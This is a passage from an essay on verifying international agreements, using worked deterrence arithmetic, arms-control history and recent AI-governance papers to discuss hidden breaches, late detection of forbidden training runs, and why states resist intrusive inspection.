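Suppose a mild ban leads to 20 breaches. Violators announce 15 and hide five, and the authority discovers one in five of the hidden ones, so it learns of 16 breaches. After it raises the sanction, ten of the violators abstain, two still announce and eight hide. With the same discovery rate, the authority now learns of 3.6 breaches on average. Known breaches have fallen by 78%, but actual breaches have fallen by only half.

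Violators can also choose how they break the rules. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will look for the route least likely to be discovered, so a set of checks is only as strong as its weakest part. If that route needs no audience, the violator can keep the breach quiet, and publicity won't add to the risk of discovery.

Announcements are also likely to come late. Daley argues that an authority that detects a forbidden training run after the model is finished and copied has "information, not a warning". *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the leading country stops and its rival secretly continues. With assumed numbers, the rival needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but 5.74 months two years later, because its computing power has kept growing. If the breach became public six months after it began, the leader would still have six months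 to respond to a breach that began at the start of the pause. If the breach began two years later, the rival would already have caught up. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months unless monitoring becomes cheaper or they cooperate on safety research.

### Why governments resist closer inspection

Inspectors could find breaches that violators never announce, but states may refuse to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control has been rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected country.

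Their model can be illustrated with invented numbers, ignoring the lower value of future gains. Secret arming costs a state 1 and has a 20% chance of succeeding in each period. Success is worth 30. An agreement is worth 10 to the state, and it loses this if it succeeds in arming or if monitors catch it trying. If monitors catch an unsuccessful attempt with probability t, the state will comply when

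(0.2 + 0.8t) × 10 ≥ 0.2 × 30 − 1.

So t has to be at least 0.375. If the chance of success rises to 30%, t has to be at least 0.71. If any inspections strong enough to raise t above 0.5 would also reveal enough military secrets to tempt the other side to attack, an agreement is possible in the slower case but not in the faster one.

Public announcements avoid this problem because they reveal only what the violator chooses to publish, but they raise t only for states that want an audience. A state also cannot prove its innocence by announcing nothing. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but its silence and its obstruction of the most intrusive inspections looked much like continued cheating. It obstructed them because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam.

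Daley applies the argument to AI. Inspectors checking a limit on training compute might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do military work. If the country restricts what they see, its rival will have more doubts and ask for more access. Better AI tools for analysing the data could make this worse, because they would help inspectors find secrets as well as breaches.

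Technology might ease the trade-off. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes special-purpose hardware in data centres and a facility that both sides trust to check the results without exposing private data. But Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many such devices. The Oxford report also predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons.

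Governments can also limit an agreement to what they can check without intrusive inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind India and Pakistan carried out in 1998.
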